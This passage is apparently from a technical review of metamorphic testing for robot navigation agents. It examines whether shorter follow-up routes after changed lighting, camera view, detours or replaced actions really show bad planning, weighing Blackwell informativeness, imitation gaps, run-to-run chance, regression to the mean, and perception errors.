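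*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Experiment P is more informative than experiment Q if someone could produce Q's results by scrambling P's, without knowing anything else about the true state. Someone with P could then scramble its result and make the same decisions they would have made with Q, so having P can't make their best expected loss worse.

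Adding a sign to the corridor can make a single case worse even though it shortens the average search. The sign points to the correct side 80 percent of the time, wherever the toilet is. The best searcher should now follow it, even when it points right, the less likely side, because the toilet is then on the right with probability 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 percent. The average search falls to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 steps, compared with 8 without the sign.

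In 14 percent of cases, however, the toilet is on the left and the sign points right. An agent that follows the sign then takes 15 steps, while one that never saw it takes 5. If a tester ran the agent with the sign and then without it, the run without the sign would be shorter in those cases, and the test would flag the agent even though it had made the best possible use of its information.

Narrowing the camera view is a change of this kind. If the narrow image were just the middle of the wide one, an agent could produce it by ignoring the edges, so the wide view would be more informative in Blackwell's sense. The best searcher would then do at least as well with the wide view on average, though not in every house. This condition doesn't hold exactly, because at a fixed image size the narrow view shows the middle in finer detail. The result also doesn't apply to a trained network that uses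 its images badly, which might well do better with less visual information.

### Comparing averages over many layouts

A weaker metamorphic relation remains valid for an agent that doesn't know the map. It compares average costs over many layouts instead of the costs of two runs in one house. Let J(π, s) be the average cost of policy π over the possible layouts of the source scenario, and let J*(s) be the lowest average cost any policy could achieve with the observations available there. J(π, f) and J*(f) are the same quantities for the follow-up scenario.

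1. Suppose that whatever a policy does in the follow-up scenario, some policy in the source scenario could do at no greater average cost. Then J*(s) ≤ J*(f).
2. The agent's average in the follow-up scenario can't be lower than the best possible average there, so J*(f) ≤ J(π, f).
3. If the agent's average is lower in the follow-up scenario, then J(π, f) < J(π, s), and therefore J*(s) < J(π, s).

The last line means that another policy would search better on average using the same observations, so the problem is how the agent searches and not just bad luck in one house.

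Step 1 holds for a temporary target if the tester fixes the detour in advance. For example, the agent in the source scenario could walk towards another object for 4 steps and then start looking for the toilet. Step 1 also holds for a replaced action, because the agent could have chosen that action itself. It holds for a narrower view to the extent that the agent could obtain the narrow image by ignoring part of the wide one. There is no equally general argument for new materials and lighting, because an agent can't usually work out how a room would have looked under a different lamp.

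In the corridor example, comparing averages distinguishes a perfect searcher from an inefficient one. Suppose the tester always sends the agent 4 steps to the right before giving it the original instruction. The follow-up run then takes 5 steps if the toilet is on the right and 15 if it is on the left, for an average of 12. The source runs average 8 steps, so the perfect searcher passes, even though 30 percent of the individual pairs are violations in which the follow-up run takes 67 percent fewer steps. A searcher that always goes right first would average 12 steps in the source runs. If the tester sent it left and it carried on to that end, it would average 8 in the follow-up runs and correctly fail the test.

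The tester has to fix the detour in advance, because otherwise its length can give the agent information about the layout. Wu and colleagues make the detour a quarter as long as the source run, whose length depends on where the target is. In the corridor, the source run is short if the toilet is on the left and long if it is on the right. With the toilet on the left, the perfect searcher would take about 1 step to the right, turn round and finish in 7 steps. With the toilet on the right, it would take 4 steps to the right and finish in 5. The average is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4 steps, which is lower than 8, so a perfect searcher would fail even the test of averages.

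Replacing the action at the midpoint of the source run has the same weakness, and so does choosing a temporary target by its distance from the source path. The tester could avoid it, for instance, by changing the tenth action in every house or by picking the temporary target before the source run.

Discarding pairs in which a run failed can remove different kinds of houses depending on the change. Counting every failure as the full 600 steps would keep all the houses in both averages. The houses should also resemble those the agent could expect to meet, which is fairly easy to arrange for the SPOC models because their training and test houses came from the same generator.

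The published results aren't enough to apply this test because they show how often the follow-up run was shorter and by how much, but not how much longer it was in the other cases. Those extra steps could easily exceed the steps saved, as they do in the corridor. The original step counts would be enough to apply the test, after allowing for random variation between runs.

### The detour and the reversed turn

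Wu and colleagues attribute their example violations to flaws in the agent's decision-making. The evidence for a flaw is incomplete in the two examples that concern route choice.

In the first, the search for a pillow, the detour showed the agent more of the house early on, and it later skipped a room that it had searched in the source run. Wu and colleagues describe the source run as "constrained by limited information". If so, the agent in that run could rule out the room only by searching it or looking elsewhere, and choosing the room may have been sensible.

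The source decision would still have been poor if the agent could have expected a better view from somewhere nearby. Suppose three rooms each lie 10 steps from a hall, and the target is equally likely to be in any of them. Searching them in turn takes 10, 30 or 50 steps, or 30 on average. If the agent can see into all three rooms from a spot 4 steps away, it can walk there and back and then go straight to the correct room, which always takes 18 steps. An agent that habitually ignores such spots searches badly, even though it takes fewer steps in the third of houses where its first guess is right.

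The detour may have revealed a real weakness, but one pair of paths isn't enough to tell a weakness from luck. The images from the start of the source run would help. If they show an open doorway with a view of several rooms, that would count against the agent, while a blank wall in that direction would mostly excuse it.

The second example, in which turning right instead of left saved over 40 steps, is easier to judge. If the tester repeated the first half of the run exactly, the agent had seen the same things in both runs when it reached the turn, and the follow-up run gave it extra information only after that.

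Wu and colleagues say that a corner at the edge of the room distracted the agent in the source run. That is possible, but if nothing in view favoured either direction, the left turn was a reasonable guess that led to a longer route. It would be a mistake if the agent had already searched the left side, or if the right side contained an obvious clue, such as a bathroom door during a search for a toilet. At the midpoint, the agent has seen more of the house than at the start, so a bad guess there is harder to justify.

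Replacing an action shortened the run in only about a fifth of cases, and the test reports only those cases. This creates a selection effect, because some arbitrary changes of direction will avoid a detour by chance.

In a simulator, the tester could check this more directly by returning the agent to the midpoint, moving the target to various plausible places the agent hasn't yet seen, and letting it continue after a left turn and after a right turn. If, for example, it needs 70 more steps on average after turning left and 50 after turning right, the left turn was a poor decision given what the agent knew. If both averages are about 60, the 40-step saving was luck.

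### What a violation can still show

The same agent found the shorter route using its own cameras, so the robot could move along that route and the model could recognise the target at the end of it. A planner with the full map, however, can produce a path that no agent could have found except by luck. Still, the agent finding the shorter route does not prove that the longer one was a mistake, because the perfect searcher in the corridor also found the 5-step route by itself once the tester had sent it the right way.

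The shorter route is also a list of actions that a developer can replay in the source scenario. By comparing it with the original run, the developer can find where the two paths separate and check what the cameras showed at that point. This is much quicker than searching all 367 steps of a long run for a doubtful decision.

Repeated violations of one kind are stronger evidence of a mistake. When two places are equally far away, the best searcher tries the likelier one first, so it should be wrong no more than half the time. Suppose an agent looking for a toilet repeatedly passes a bathroom door on its way to an equally distant living room. If turning it towards the bathroom shortens most of these searches, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The distances have to be similar because a good searcher may often check an unlikely place first if it is close. The developer also has to count the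 houses in which the turn made the route longer.

The hindsight standard becomes fairer as an agent learns a building's layout. A household robot that has fetched things from the same kitchen a hundred times should hardly need to search for it. If the robot keeps a map, a needlessly long route through familiar rooms is much harder to excuse. The SPOC models start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't benefit from this experience.

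### Learning from a teacher that knows the map

An agent can also search badly because its training examples came from a program that never had to search. In imitation learning, a model (the student) is trained on examples from a program or person (the teacher). The teacher for the SPOC models had access to the exact position of every object.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines the imitation gap as the difference between the teacher's policy and what the student can learn from it. The paper proves that a student trained in the standard way learns the average of the teacher's actions over all situations it cannot tell apart. If the teacher goes left in 70 percent of those situations and right in 30 percent, the student learns to go left with probability 0.7.

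This is the wrong lesson for the corridor, where the best searcher always goes left first. Even if the student turns round correctly at an empty end, it takes an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 12 = 9.2 steps instead of 8. It starts in the wrong direction in 42 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for the best searcher. Only the extra 12 percentage points are due to bad searching, and a test that flags every wrong start can't distinguish them from the other 30.

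The student may not turn round correctly either. In the teacher's routes, an agent that starts to the left always finds the target on the left, so its earlier actions show where the target is. When the student runs by itself, it makes that first choice without any information about the target, so its earlier actions no longer show this. Because the network has learned to rely on them, it may still commit to one direction as if it had seen the map. The training routes also contain no example of what to do after reaching an end where the target is absent.

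Weihs and colleagues illustrate a different failure with a row of squares. The agent starts in the middle, the goal is at one end, and the agent can see only a short distance. If the teacher supplies the correct direction from every square the agent might visit, half of that advice is "left" and half is "right", so the agent learns to choose at random at each step until it sees an end. With ten squares on each side and a view of one square, seeing an end takes 81 steps on average, whereas walking straight in either direction takes 9.

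A teacher with full knowledge may also never demonstrate the best action for an agent without it. Another example from Weihs and colleagues has four doors. The first opens with a code, which the agent could learn by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three gives 2, and the remaining two give −2 each. The teacher knows which door is best and opens it immediately, so the student, which doesn't know what is behind them, learns to pick one of those three at random and gets −2/3 on average. It never learns to open the first door, which would be its best choice. Looking into several rooms may be a similar case in navigation, since a program with the map has no reason to do it.

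Some training methods can reduce the gap between teacher and student. Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate the teacher only where the student's observations are enough to predict the teacher's action, and learn from rewards elsewhere. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for actions the student can't reproduce.

The evidence on how much the gap affects navigation is mixed. *Habitat-Web* (2022) reports that agents navigated accurately and searched strategically when they imitated people, but did neither when they imitated shortest paths. Ehsani and colleagues cite earlier success rates of 4.4 percent for agents trained on shortest paths and about 35 percent for agents trained on human routes. Their own models trained on shortest paths did far better than those earlier agents, and searched better than a model trained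 on exploratory routes.

Ehsani and colleagues think the variety of their houses explains the result. With the same number of training episodes, a model trained in 100 houses found the object in 43.5 percent of tests, and one trained in 10,000 houses found it in 57.0 percent. This shows that variety helps, but not that it closes the gap between the models and the best searcher without a map, because none of their comparisons measured that gap.

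More recent work mostly favours training on routes that include searching. Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, used the same method to train a navigation model on shortest paths and, separately, on routes from each of several exploring programs. In unfamiliar buildings, the model succeeded in 11 percent of episodes after training on shortest paths and 18 percent after training on the best explorer's routes. For kinds of object absent from training, the rates did not clearly differ, at 12 and 13 percent. In *Learning Goal-Oriented Vision-and-Language Navigation with Self-Improving Demonstrations at Scale* (2025), agents trained on their own exploration routes beat agents trained on shortest paths, while random routes gave no such advantage.

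Some developers no longer use shortest paths as training examples for object search. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two million training samples from routes generated by taking a random branch at each junction and turning back at dead ends. The team chose these routes because going straight to the goal doesn't resemble a realistic search. Under the formal definition, nearly all of them would count as non-optimal decisions.

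## How much of the difference between two runs is chance?

An agent that searches the same house twice, with nothing changed, may take 140 steps the first time and 110 the second. If the tester had dimmed the lights in between, Wu and colleagues would count the pair as a violation, even if the lights had made no difference. They don't report how much the agents' routes vary when nothing is changed, and nearly all of their violation rates are low enough for chance alone to explain.

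A shorter route that passes a replay still proves that the source run was too long, whatever the cause. But because of chance, a developer can't be sure that the change between the runs led to the shorter route, or that the agent would take the long route again.

### Where the variation comes from

The SPOC models draw each action at random from the probabilities they compute. As Ehsani and colleagues describe, the drawn action then becomes part of the model's input at the next step, so one unusual draw can influence the rest of the run. Even when the model gives one action a very high probability at each step, it will draw a different one occasionally. If the most likely action has a probability of 99 percent at every step, the chance of taking it 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 90 percent, it is about 1 in 38,000. Many of these deviations add only a step or two,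 but one might take the agent through a different door.

Ehsani and colleagues apply random colour changes, blurring and cropping to the camera images during testing, which adds another source of variation. Two runs from the same spot can start with slightly different pictures even if the tester hasn't changed the lighting.

Simulators can vary too. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant differences between repeated tests in the driving simulator CARLA with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a later study by Osikowicz and colleagues judged a third of its CARLA scenarios potentially unreliable for this reason. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image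 rendering and programs running in parallel as causes. AI2-THOR also runs on a game engine, but it carries out one action at a time and then returns an image, so timing probably affects it less than it affects simulated traffic.

Removing the random draws doesn't always remove the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined software-writing agents at temperature 0, where a language model should always choose its most probable output. Their success rate still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points.

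Even a repeatable agent can choose its route arbitrarily. Suppose a model always takes the most probable action, and at a junction it assigns a 50.1 percent probability to turning left and 49.9 percent to turning right. Slightly warmer lamplight could reverse the order and send the agent into the right-hand room. The light doesn't make that room a better choice, so the new route is about as likely to be longer as shorter.

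### What repeated evaluations have found

Average scores in object search are fairly stable between runs. *Distilling LLM Prior to Flow Model for Generalizable Agent's Imagination* (2025) reports success rates between 41.0 and 42.2 percent for one agent evaluated with five random seeds. In *Beyond Spatial Benchmarks* (2026), four separately trained copies of an agent had SPL scores between 34.7 and 36.1 on one set of buildings. The spread is sometimes wider, as in *ProCompNav* (2026), where one method had a success rate of 20.3 percent with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three seeds.

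Averages can be stable across runs even when individual routes vary widely. If success in each of 2,000 episodes were decided by a fair coin toss, the overall success rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points, even though the result of any one episode would be unpredictable.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found this pattern in agents that move around a simple grid world. Evaluating the same trained networks three more times barely changed the average score. For networks with a memory, it was 84.0 in one set of evaluations and 83.9 in the other. But in 8 of 30 cases, new random seeds changed the verdict on whether a network had learned the task.

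These studies don't measure how much the length of a SPOC model's route varies within one house, which a tester would need to know to interpret a single pair of runs.

### How many violations would chance produce?

Let S be the number of steps in the source run and F the number in the follow-up run. Suppose the change has no effect, so the two runs are interchangeable and swapping their labels would leave every probability the same. Then F is as likely to be smaller than S as to be larger:

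P(F < S) = P(F > S).

The only other possibility is that they are equal, and the three probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

P(F < S) = ½ [1 − P(F = S)].

The violation rate is half the share of pairs with unequal lengths, so it can't exceed 50 percent. It reaches that maximum if no two runs have the same length.

Violations occurred in 37 percent of the pairs that tested changes to materials and lighting. If those changes had no effect, the follow-up run would be shorter as often as it was longer, so about 74 percent of the pairs would have unequal lengths and the other 26 percent would be ties.

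The published rate also fits quite different results, depending on how many pairs were ties. If there were none, the follow-up run was longer in 63 percent of pairs, so the changes usually made the agent slower. If half the pairs were ties, the follow-up run was longer in only 13 percent, and the changes made the agent faster more often than slower.

Chance can also produce large savings. Suppose an agent's route in one house takes 100, 150, 200 or 350 steps, each with a probability of one quarter. Two independent runs have the same length a quarter of the time, and half of the remaining pairs are violations, so the violation rate is 37.5 percent. The smallest possible saving, from 200 steps to 150, is 25 percent, so every violation is in the severe band.

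A detour makes the follow-up run less likely to be shorter by chance, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that in the follow-up run, in the same house, the agent first spends a quarter as many steps as the whole source run took on reaching a temporary target. It then needs 100, 150, 200 or 350 more steps, with the same probabilities as before. The follow-up run is shorter than the source run in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations, or 31 percent. The average rate for temporary targets in the experiments was 33.6 percent.

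Only one result is clearly above 50 percent. In short cases with a temporary target, SigLIP-Det had violations in 41 of 61 pairs, or 67.2 percent. If the two runs in each pair were interchangeable, the average would be at most 30.5 violations, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so 41 is about 2.7 standard deviations above that. This is less surprising because it is the most extreme of 48 results, but the detour should have pushed the rate below 50 percent. Something other than chance probably contributed, such as a useful view from the detour or a mistake in counting the detour's steps.

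The more follow-up runs a tester tries, the more likely it is that at least one will be shorter than the source run by chance. If the source run and k follow-up runs are interchangeable and there are no ties, the source run is the shortest with probability 1/(k + 1). At least one follow-up run would therefore be shorter than the source run in 50 percent of cases with one follow-up run, 80 percent with four, and 90 percent with nine. A tester who tries many changes and reports the one that gave the shortest route needs to allow for this.

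### Why a very long run is usually followed by a shorter one

In the house with four possible route lengths, a source run of 350 steps has a 75 percent chance of a shorter follow-up run, and the average saving is 150 steps. A source run of 100 steps never has a shorter follow-up run. The agent and the house are the same in both cases, but the 350-step run was unusually long, so the next run is likely to be closer to the average.

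Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It occurs whenever two measurements of the same thing are imperfectly correlated. If the measurements have the same average and spread, and their correlation is r, the second will on average be r times as far from the mean as the first. In *Memory or a Clock?*, networks with memory were evaluated twice, and their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81. We would therefore expect a network that scored 10 points above average in one evaluation to score about 8 points above average in the next.

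Route lengths in single houses may be less consistent than those averages. Suppose the average route over all houses is 150 steps and the correlation between two runs in the same house is 0.5. After a source run of 367 steps, the expected length of a second run is 150 + 0.5 × 217, or about 259 steps. The second run would be 29 percent shorter without any change to the scenario.

The toilet search went from 367 steps to 113, a larger drop than we would expect from this example. But Wu and colleagues picked it to illustrate the method, and a striking example is more likely than an ordinary one to begin with an unlucky run. Repeating the original search ten times without changes would help show whether that happened here. If the repeats all took between 340 and 390 steps, that would suggest the agent usually takes the long route. If they ranged from 100 to 370, that would suggest it often finds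 a good route and happened to miss it the first time.

Regression to the mean can also affect all four changes at once, because they are measured against the same source run. Suppose all four follow-up runs are shorter than the source run. If each comparison were a separate coin toss, this would happen 1 time in 16. But with a shared source run, it happens 1 time in 5 when the five runs differ only by chance, because each run is equally likely to be the longest.

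### Running the source scenario again

In a repeat-run control, the tester runs the unchanged source scenario again and compares the two path lengths by the same rule. Suppose the repeat is shorter than the first run in 33 percent of houses, and the run with different lighting is shorter in 37 percent. Then the new lighting added only 4 percentage points, and the tester could have found most of the long routes by running the agent again.

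The control run has to start varying at the same point as the changed run. If the tester replaces an action at the midpoint, the control would replay the shared first half and then let the agent choose every action from there on, including the one the tester would have replaced. A full rerun could vary from the first step and would exaggerate the noise.

If the agent always repeats its route exactly, an unchanged rerun gives no information about near-ties like the one at the junction. The tester could instead make changes too small to matter, such as making the lamps 1 percent brighter, and see how often the route changes. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (Nair, Peng and Ravindran, 2026) includes a similar control in tests of neural networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The control rewrites the input file without changing its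 meaning, for example by reordering entries or writing 1 as 1.0. The paper uses a numerical threshold to separate rounding errors from larger discrepancies. Renumbering the connection points of a small grid changed one prediction by about 30,000 times that threshold, which is too much for rounding to explain.

Nair and colleagues also use the same random numbers for both runs in a pair. This helps less in navigation because once the agent enters a different room in one run, the same random number is applied to a different set of probabilities, and the two runs then have little in common. Fixing the seed makes a long route repeatable, but the route may still be a chance result of that seed.

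An easier check is to count the pairs in which the follow-up run was longer. Wu and colleagues don't report this number, but they could calculate it without new runs because their algorithm records both step counts. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the follow-up run was shorter in 37, longer in 12 and equal in 51. If chance alone decided which run was shorter in the 49 unequal pairs, the follow-up run would be shorter in about 24.5 of them, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A count of 37 would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that something in the original scene misled the agent. If the follow-up run was shorter in 37 pairs and longer in 37, there would be no sign of this.

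### Did the agents repeat their routes?

Wu and colleagues don't say whether they fixed the random seeds or let the models draw their actions freely. In their formula, the planner always takes the most probable action, but the published SPOC models sample their actions. Some of their results give indirect evidence about which they used.

Adding random noise to the networks' weights seldom led to shorter routes, which is one clue to the role of chance. The rate was zero for SigLIP and SigLIP-Nav, and highest for SigLIP-Det, at 7.8 percent. If the models had sampled their actions freely and the noise had been slight, the second run should often have been shorter by chance. The zeros could mean that the models were deterministic and the noise was too weak to change any action, or that the damaged models seldom found their targets. The higher rate for SigLIP-Det fits the second explanation a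 little better, because the box around the target might help a damaged network to succeed. The damaged models' success rates would help to decide between the two.

The replaced action provides better evidence. It adds only one or two steps if the agent recovers well. If the second half of each route varied widely from run to run, these extra steps would hardly matter, and nearly half of the pairs would be violations. In fact, 99 of 475 pairs, or 21 percent, were violations. This suggests that the agent often returned to almost the same route and finished a step or two later.

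If SigLIP's success were equally likely in every house and independent between runs, both runs would succeed in about 60 of 200 pairs. The published percentages imply that an average of 106 pairs were kept. Unless many of those pairs include a failure, this also suggests that the agent succeeded in mostly the same houses both times.

So the runs were probably more repeatable than they would have been under free sampling. This is an inference from summary figures, and rerunning each task once with nothing changed would give much better evidence. If the inference is right, most of the route changes under new lighting were responses to the altered images, not random draws. Those responses could still have been arbitrary, in which case the chance level applies to them too.

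### What happens when the tester discards failed runs

Leaving out pairs with a failed run can raise the violation rate when the change makes failure more likely, because the follow-up runs that wander longest reach the 600-step limit.

Suppose the source run succeeds in 100 houses, and the tester narrows the camera view for the follow-up run. The follow-up run is shorter in 30 houses, longer in 30, and runs out of time in 40. The violation rate is 50 percent (30 of 60) if the tester discards the failures, but 30 percent if the tester keeps them. Discarding them also makes the change look harmless, since equal numbers of runs got shorter and longer, even though the agent did worse in 70 of the 100 houses.

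If the change has no effect on the agent, the source run is as likely to fail as the follow-up run. Discarding failures then removes both kinds of pair equally, and the chance level is still half the share of remaining pairs that are unequal.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, violations make up 33 percent of the counted pairs but only 19 percent of all 3,200 pairs. How much discarding the other pairs distorts the result depends on how many of them failed only in the follow-up run.

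### How precise are the rates?

A violation rate measured on a limited number of houses would vary even if the agent behaved perfectly consistently, because another set of houses would give another rate. For a true rate p and n independent pairs, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

With a rate of 30 percent and 200 pairs, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. With 100 pairs, close to the number that remained for most models, the standard error is 4.6 points and the interval extends about 9 points either way.

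Some comparisons between models are therefore weak. With new materials and lighting, for example, DINOv2's rate was 6.6 points lower than SigLIP's, but the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

The results for separate route lengths are even less precise. With a narrower view, DINOv2 had violations in 7 of 16 long cases (43.8 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval is about 23 to 67 percent.

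Pooling all 1,888 pairs would give a standard error of 1.1 points if the pairs were independent, but they probably aren't. The benchmark has an average of 195 episodes per task, so the 200 source tasks must be largely the same for every model and relation. A house with a confusing layout could cause violations in many of the 16 combinations.

### A test with an explicit tolerance

Valle and colleagues allow for some variation in their tests of robot arms. They measure the difference between two gripper paths by the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish. Two paths that stay 5 centimetres apart have a distance of 5 centimetres, even if the robot follows one of them more slowly.

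The tests use five metamorphic relations. Replacing "pick the apple" with "grab the apple", adding an irrelevant object or changing the brightness should change the path by no more than the tolerance. Changing the instruction to "don't pick the apple" should change the path by at least a minimum amount. Moving the target should change the path roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The table shows how the results over 9,320 pairs depend on the tolerance. A separate automatic check determined whether the robot completed its task in the follow-up run.

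| Tolerance | Violations | Violations in which the task also failed | Task failures without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 7,182 | 3,655 | 640 |
| 20 cm | 4,510 | 2,519 | 1,776 |
| 30 cm | 2,300 | 1,418 | 2,877 |

Loosening the tolerance raises the share of violations that are also task failures from 51 percent to 62 percent, but the test then misses more failures. Valle and colleagues consider a tolerance of 20 centimetres the best compromise.

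Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis of their test results. About 80, 50 and 20 percent of pairs should therefore exceed them whatever the cause, which is close to what happened. The tolerances don't measure how much the robot's path varies when nothing is changed. To account for that variation, a tester could run each source case many times unchanged and choose a tolerance that 95 percent of the pairs of unchanged runs stayed within. Noise alone would then cause a violation in about 5 percent of tests.

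The noise may be substantial. One of the five models they tested is GR00T-N1.5. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers repeated an experiment with that model ten times on a different set of tasks, keeping the scenes identical but letting the noise in its action generator vary. In one set-up, the average success rate had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, with swings of 8 to 10 points between identical experiments.

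Valle and colleagues started only from successful source runs, so regression to the mean could account for some of the failures in the follow-up runs. A robot that succeeds half the time at random would fail half of its follow-up runs even if nothing changed. The robots failed 4,295 of the 9,320 follow-up runs, or 46 percent, and without repeats of the unchanged source runs, it isn't clear how many of those failures the changes caused.

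### Comparing many runs instead of two

Statistical metamorphic testing replaces each single run with a sample of runs. Guderlei and Mayer introduced it for programs with random outputs. Yoo's *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation* describes the procedure for programs that search for good solutions partly at random. The tester runs the program N times on the original problem and N times on the changed one, then uses a statistical test to check whether the average results differ.

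Yoo applied this to a program that chooses which features to include in the next release of a piece of software within a budget. Listing the features in a different order shouldn't affect the quality of the result. Yoo checked the method by mutation testing, using 96 altered versions of the program, 10 of which behaved exactly like the original. The method was effective against certain classes of fault.

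A navigation test would need a one-sided comparison, because the follow-up runs are allowed to be longer. Suppose the length of a route in one house has a standard deviation of 80 steps, and a change shortens the average by 60. To detect this four times out of five, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 22 runs of each of the two scenarios. For 200 houses, that is 8,800 runs instead of 400. *AgentAssay* (2026), which combines metamorphic relations with statistical tests for AI agents, reduces the number of runs partly through sequential analysis, in which the tester stops as soon as the results are clear enough.

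Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, which Yoo used, would also help with failed runs. It ranks the results from both samples together and checks whether one sample tends to rank higher. Runs that reached the 600-step limit can share the last rank, so the tester doesn't have to discard them.

Repeated runs in one house show whether the agent habitually takes a long route there, while single runs in many houses show whether it searches badly on average. Only the comparison across houses remains valid for an agent without a map. A tester who checks 200 houses separately, each at a 5 percent risk of false alarm, should expect up to 10 false alarms and so needs a stricter threshold for each house.

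A statistical test also can't show whether one particular run was faulty, as the review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) points out, and it can't make a doubtful relation valid. In *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018), Rounds and Kanewala tried 17 relations on genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating evolution, and had to modify three of the relations because they failed too often.

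The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* finds that studies of language models also often test only once or a few times, and it recommends repeated runs and significance tests. It also warns that testers can miss a fault when a relation holds in the few runs they try but fails in later ones. For example, a navigation agent that happens to take a good route in its source run can pass all four tests, even if it usually wanders through the same house for 300 steps.

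## Does a violation point to bad planning or to bad perception?

A violation can point to either. An agent may take a long route because it searches badly, or because it walks past the target without recognising it. A change to the camera or the lighting can make the target easier to recognise, and the follow-up run may then be shorter even if the agent chooses its routes well. The two faults also need different remedies, since training an agent on better routes won't help much if it can't tell a white bed from a white wall.

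### The bed and the chair

Wu and colleagues attribute two of their four example violations largely to object recognition. In one, an agent took 149 steps to find a bed in the original lighting and 44 in dimmer light. They say the strong original light blurred the image and left little contrast between the bed and its background, so the agent entered the right room, missed the bed and kept searching. In the dimmer light, the bed stood out. If so, continuing to search was sensible, because the agent had not detected a bed in the room.

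In the other example, an agent with 75 percent of its original field of view noticed a chair that it had missed with the full view. Wu and colleagues point out that the chair filled more of the narrower image and contrasted more with its surroundings. They also suggest that the agent searched more aggressively with the narrower view. The two paths can't show which explanation is right, because recognising the chair from further away and searching more boldly would both make the agent finish early.

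Despite these explanations, Wu and colleagues conclude that all four examples reveal "flaws in its decision-making logic". In the SPOC models, a single network turns images into actions, so it is hard to say where perception ends and decision-making begins. In practice, a detour can be called a perception fault if correct information about what the cameras show would have prevented it, and a planning fault if the agent would have made it even with that information.

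### Why a narrower view can be easier to read

If the image keeps the same number of pixels, narrowing the field of view makes those pixels cover a smaller part of the room. The agent loses the edges of the scene but sees the middle in finer detail.

Suppose the tester narrows a camera's horizontal field of view from 90 degrees to 67.5 degrees, a factor of 0.75. An object straight ahead then looks about 1.5 times as large (tan(45°) / tan(33.75°)). If the model can recognise a chair only when it reaches a certain size in the image, and could previously recognise one up to 4 metres ahead, the model can now recognise it up to 6 metres ahead.

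The narrower camera may even let the agent check more of the floor at a glance. With a field of view θ and a recognition distance D, the area in which the agent can recognise a chair is a triangle of

D² tan(θ/2).

The wide view covers 4² × 1 = 16 square metres, and the narrow view covers 6² × 0.67, or about 24 square metres. With the narrow view, the agent can no longer see chairs close by on either side, but it sees a larger area further ahead. In a small room, the walls cancel this advantage. If the far wall is 4 metres away, the wide view still covers 16 square metres and the narrow view only about 11.

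Whether changing the camera's field of view makes the search harder depends on the room. Under Blackwell's condition, one image is less informative than another if someone could produce it by scrambling the other. Neither image meets this condition, because the wide one lacks the fine detail and the narrow one lacks the edges.

The larger image could also mislead the agent. The SPOC models have no depth sensor, and if they judge distance partly by apparent size, a chair 3 metres away will look 2 metres away. An agent that stops there is too far from the chair and fails. The detection algorithm then discards the pair, so the published violation rate includes the runs in which the magnified image helped but leaves out these failures.

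### Why different lighting can be easier to read

An image taken in dimmer light can show an edge that is lost in bright light. Many digital images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 and record anything brighter as 255. Suppose a pale bed in strong light would have a brightness of 300 and the wall behind it 270. The image records both as 255, so the edge of the bed disappears. With half the light, their values are 150 and 135, and the edge is visible. Brighter light could similarly reveal edges in a dark room.

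Coloured light has similar effects. A red blanket and a white wall can look almost the same under a pure red lamp but different under a white one. Changing materials might make a bed frame dark, so that it stands out against a pale wall, or pale, so that it blends in. The tester's random choice is as likely to make objects easier to distinguish as it is to make them harder to distinguish.

The lighting changes in the experiments could brighten a scene as well as dim it, and the filter that selects follow-up cases doesn't check whether the target has become easier to see.

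### How image changes usually affect navigation

Poor images generally make navigation worse. RobustNav (Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) was an early benchmark for measuring this. According to *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), RobustNav found that performance dropped substantially when the images or the robot's movements were disturbed. *NavTrust* tested seven newer agents with eight kinds of image damage, including blur, uneven darkness, splashes on the lens and a black patch in the middle of the picture.

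Mild damage lowered success rates by about 6 to 7 percent on average. Darkness combined with camera noise was much more harmful to agents that relied only on colour images. It lowered success by about 29 percent for NaVid, which follows route instructions, and 31 percent for PSL, which searches for objects. VLFM, an object-search agent, also uses a depth sensor to build a map, and its success rate changed by at most a couple of percentage points in low light. But when Jiang and colleagues added noise to the depth readings, its success rate fell from 50 percent to zero.

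The agents that still succeeded with damaged images typically took longer routes. In one trial with a real robot, an agent called ETPNav needed 25 steps in normal conditions and 50 with darkness and noise. After training on damaged images, it needed 42.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, also found that agents with only colour images performed significantly worse in low light, while agents with depth information were less affected. Performance differed between the humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots they tested in a physically realistic simulator, mainly because the cameras were at different heights.

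The SPOC models use only colour images, so they are probably sensitive to lighting, although training with randomly altered colours may make them less so. The 44-step search for the bed goes against the usual trend, perhaps because the original lighting was unusually bad for that bed or because the shorter route was luck.

### Keeping the changed images no easier to read

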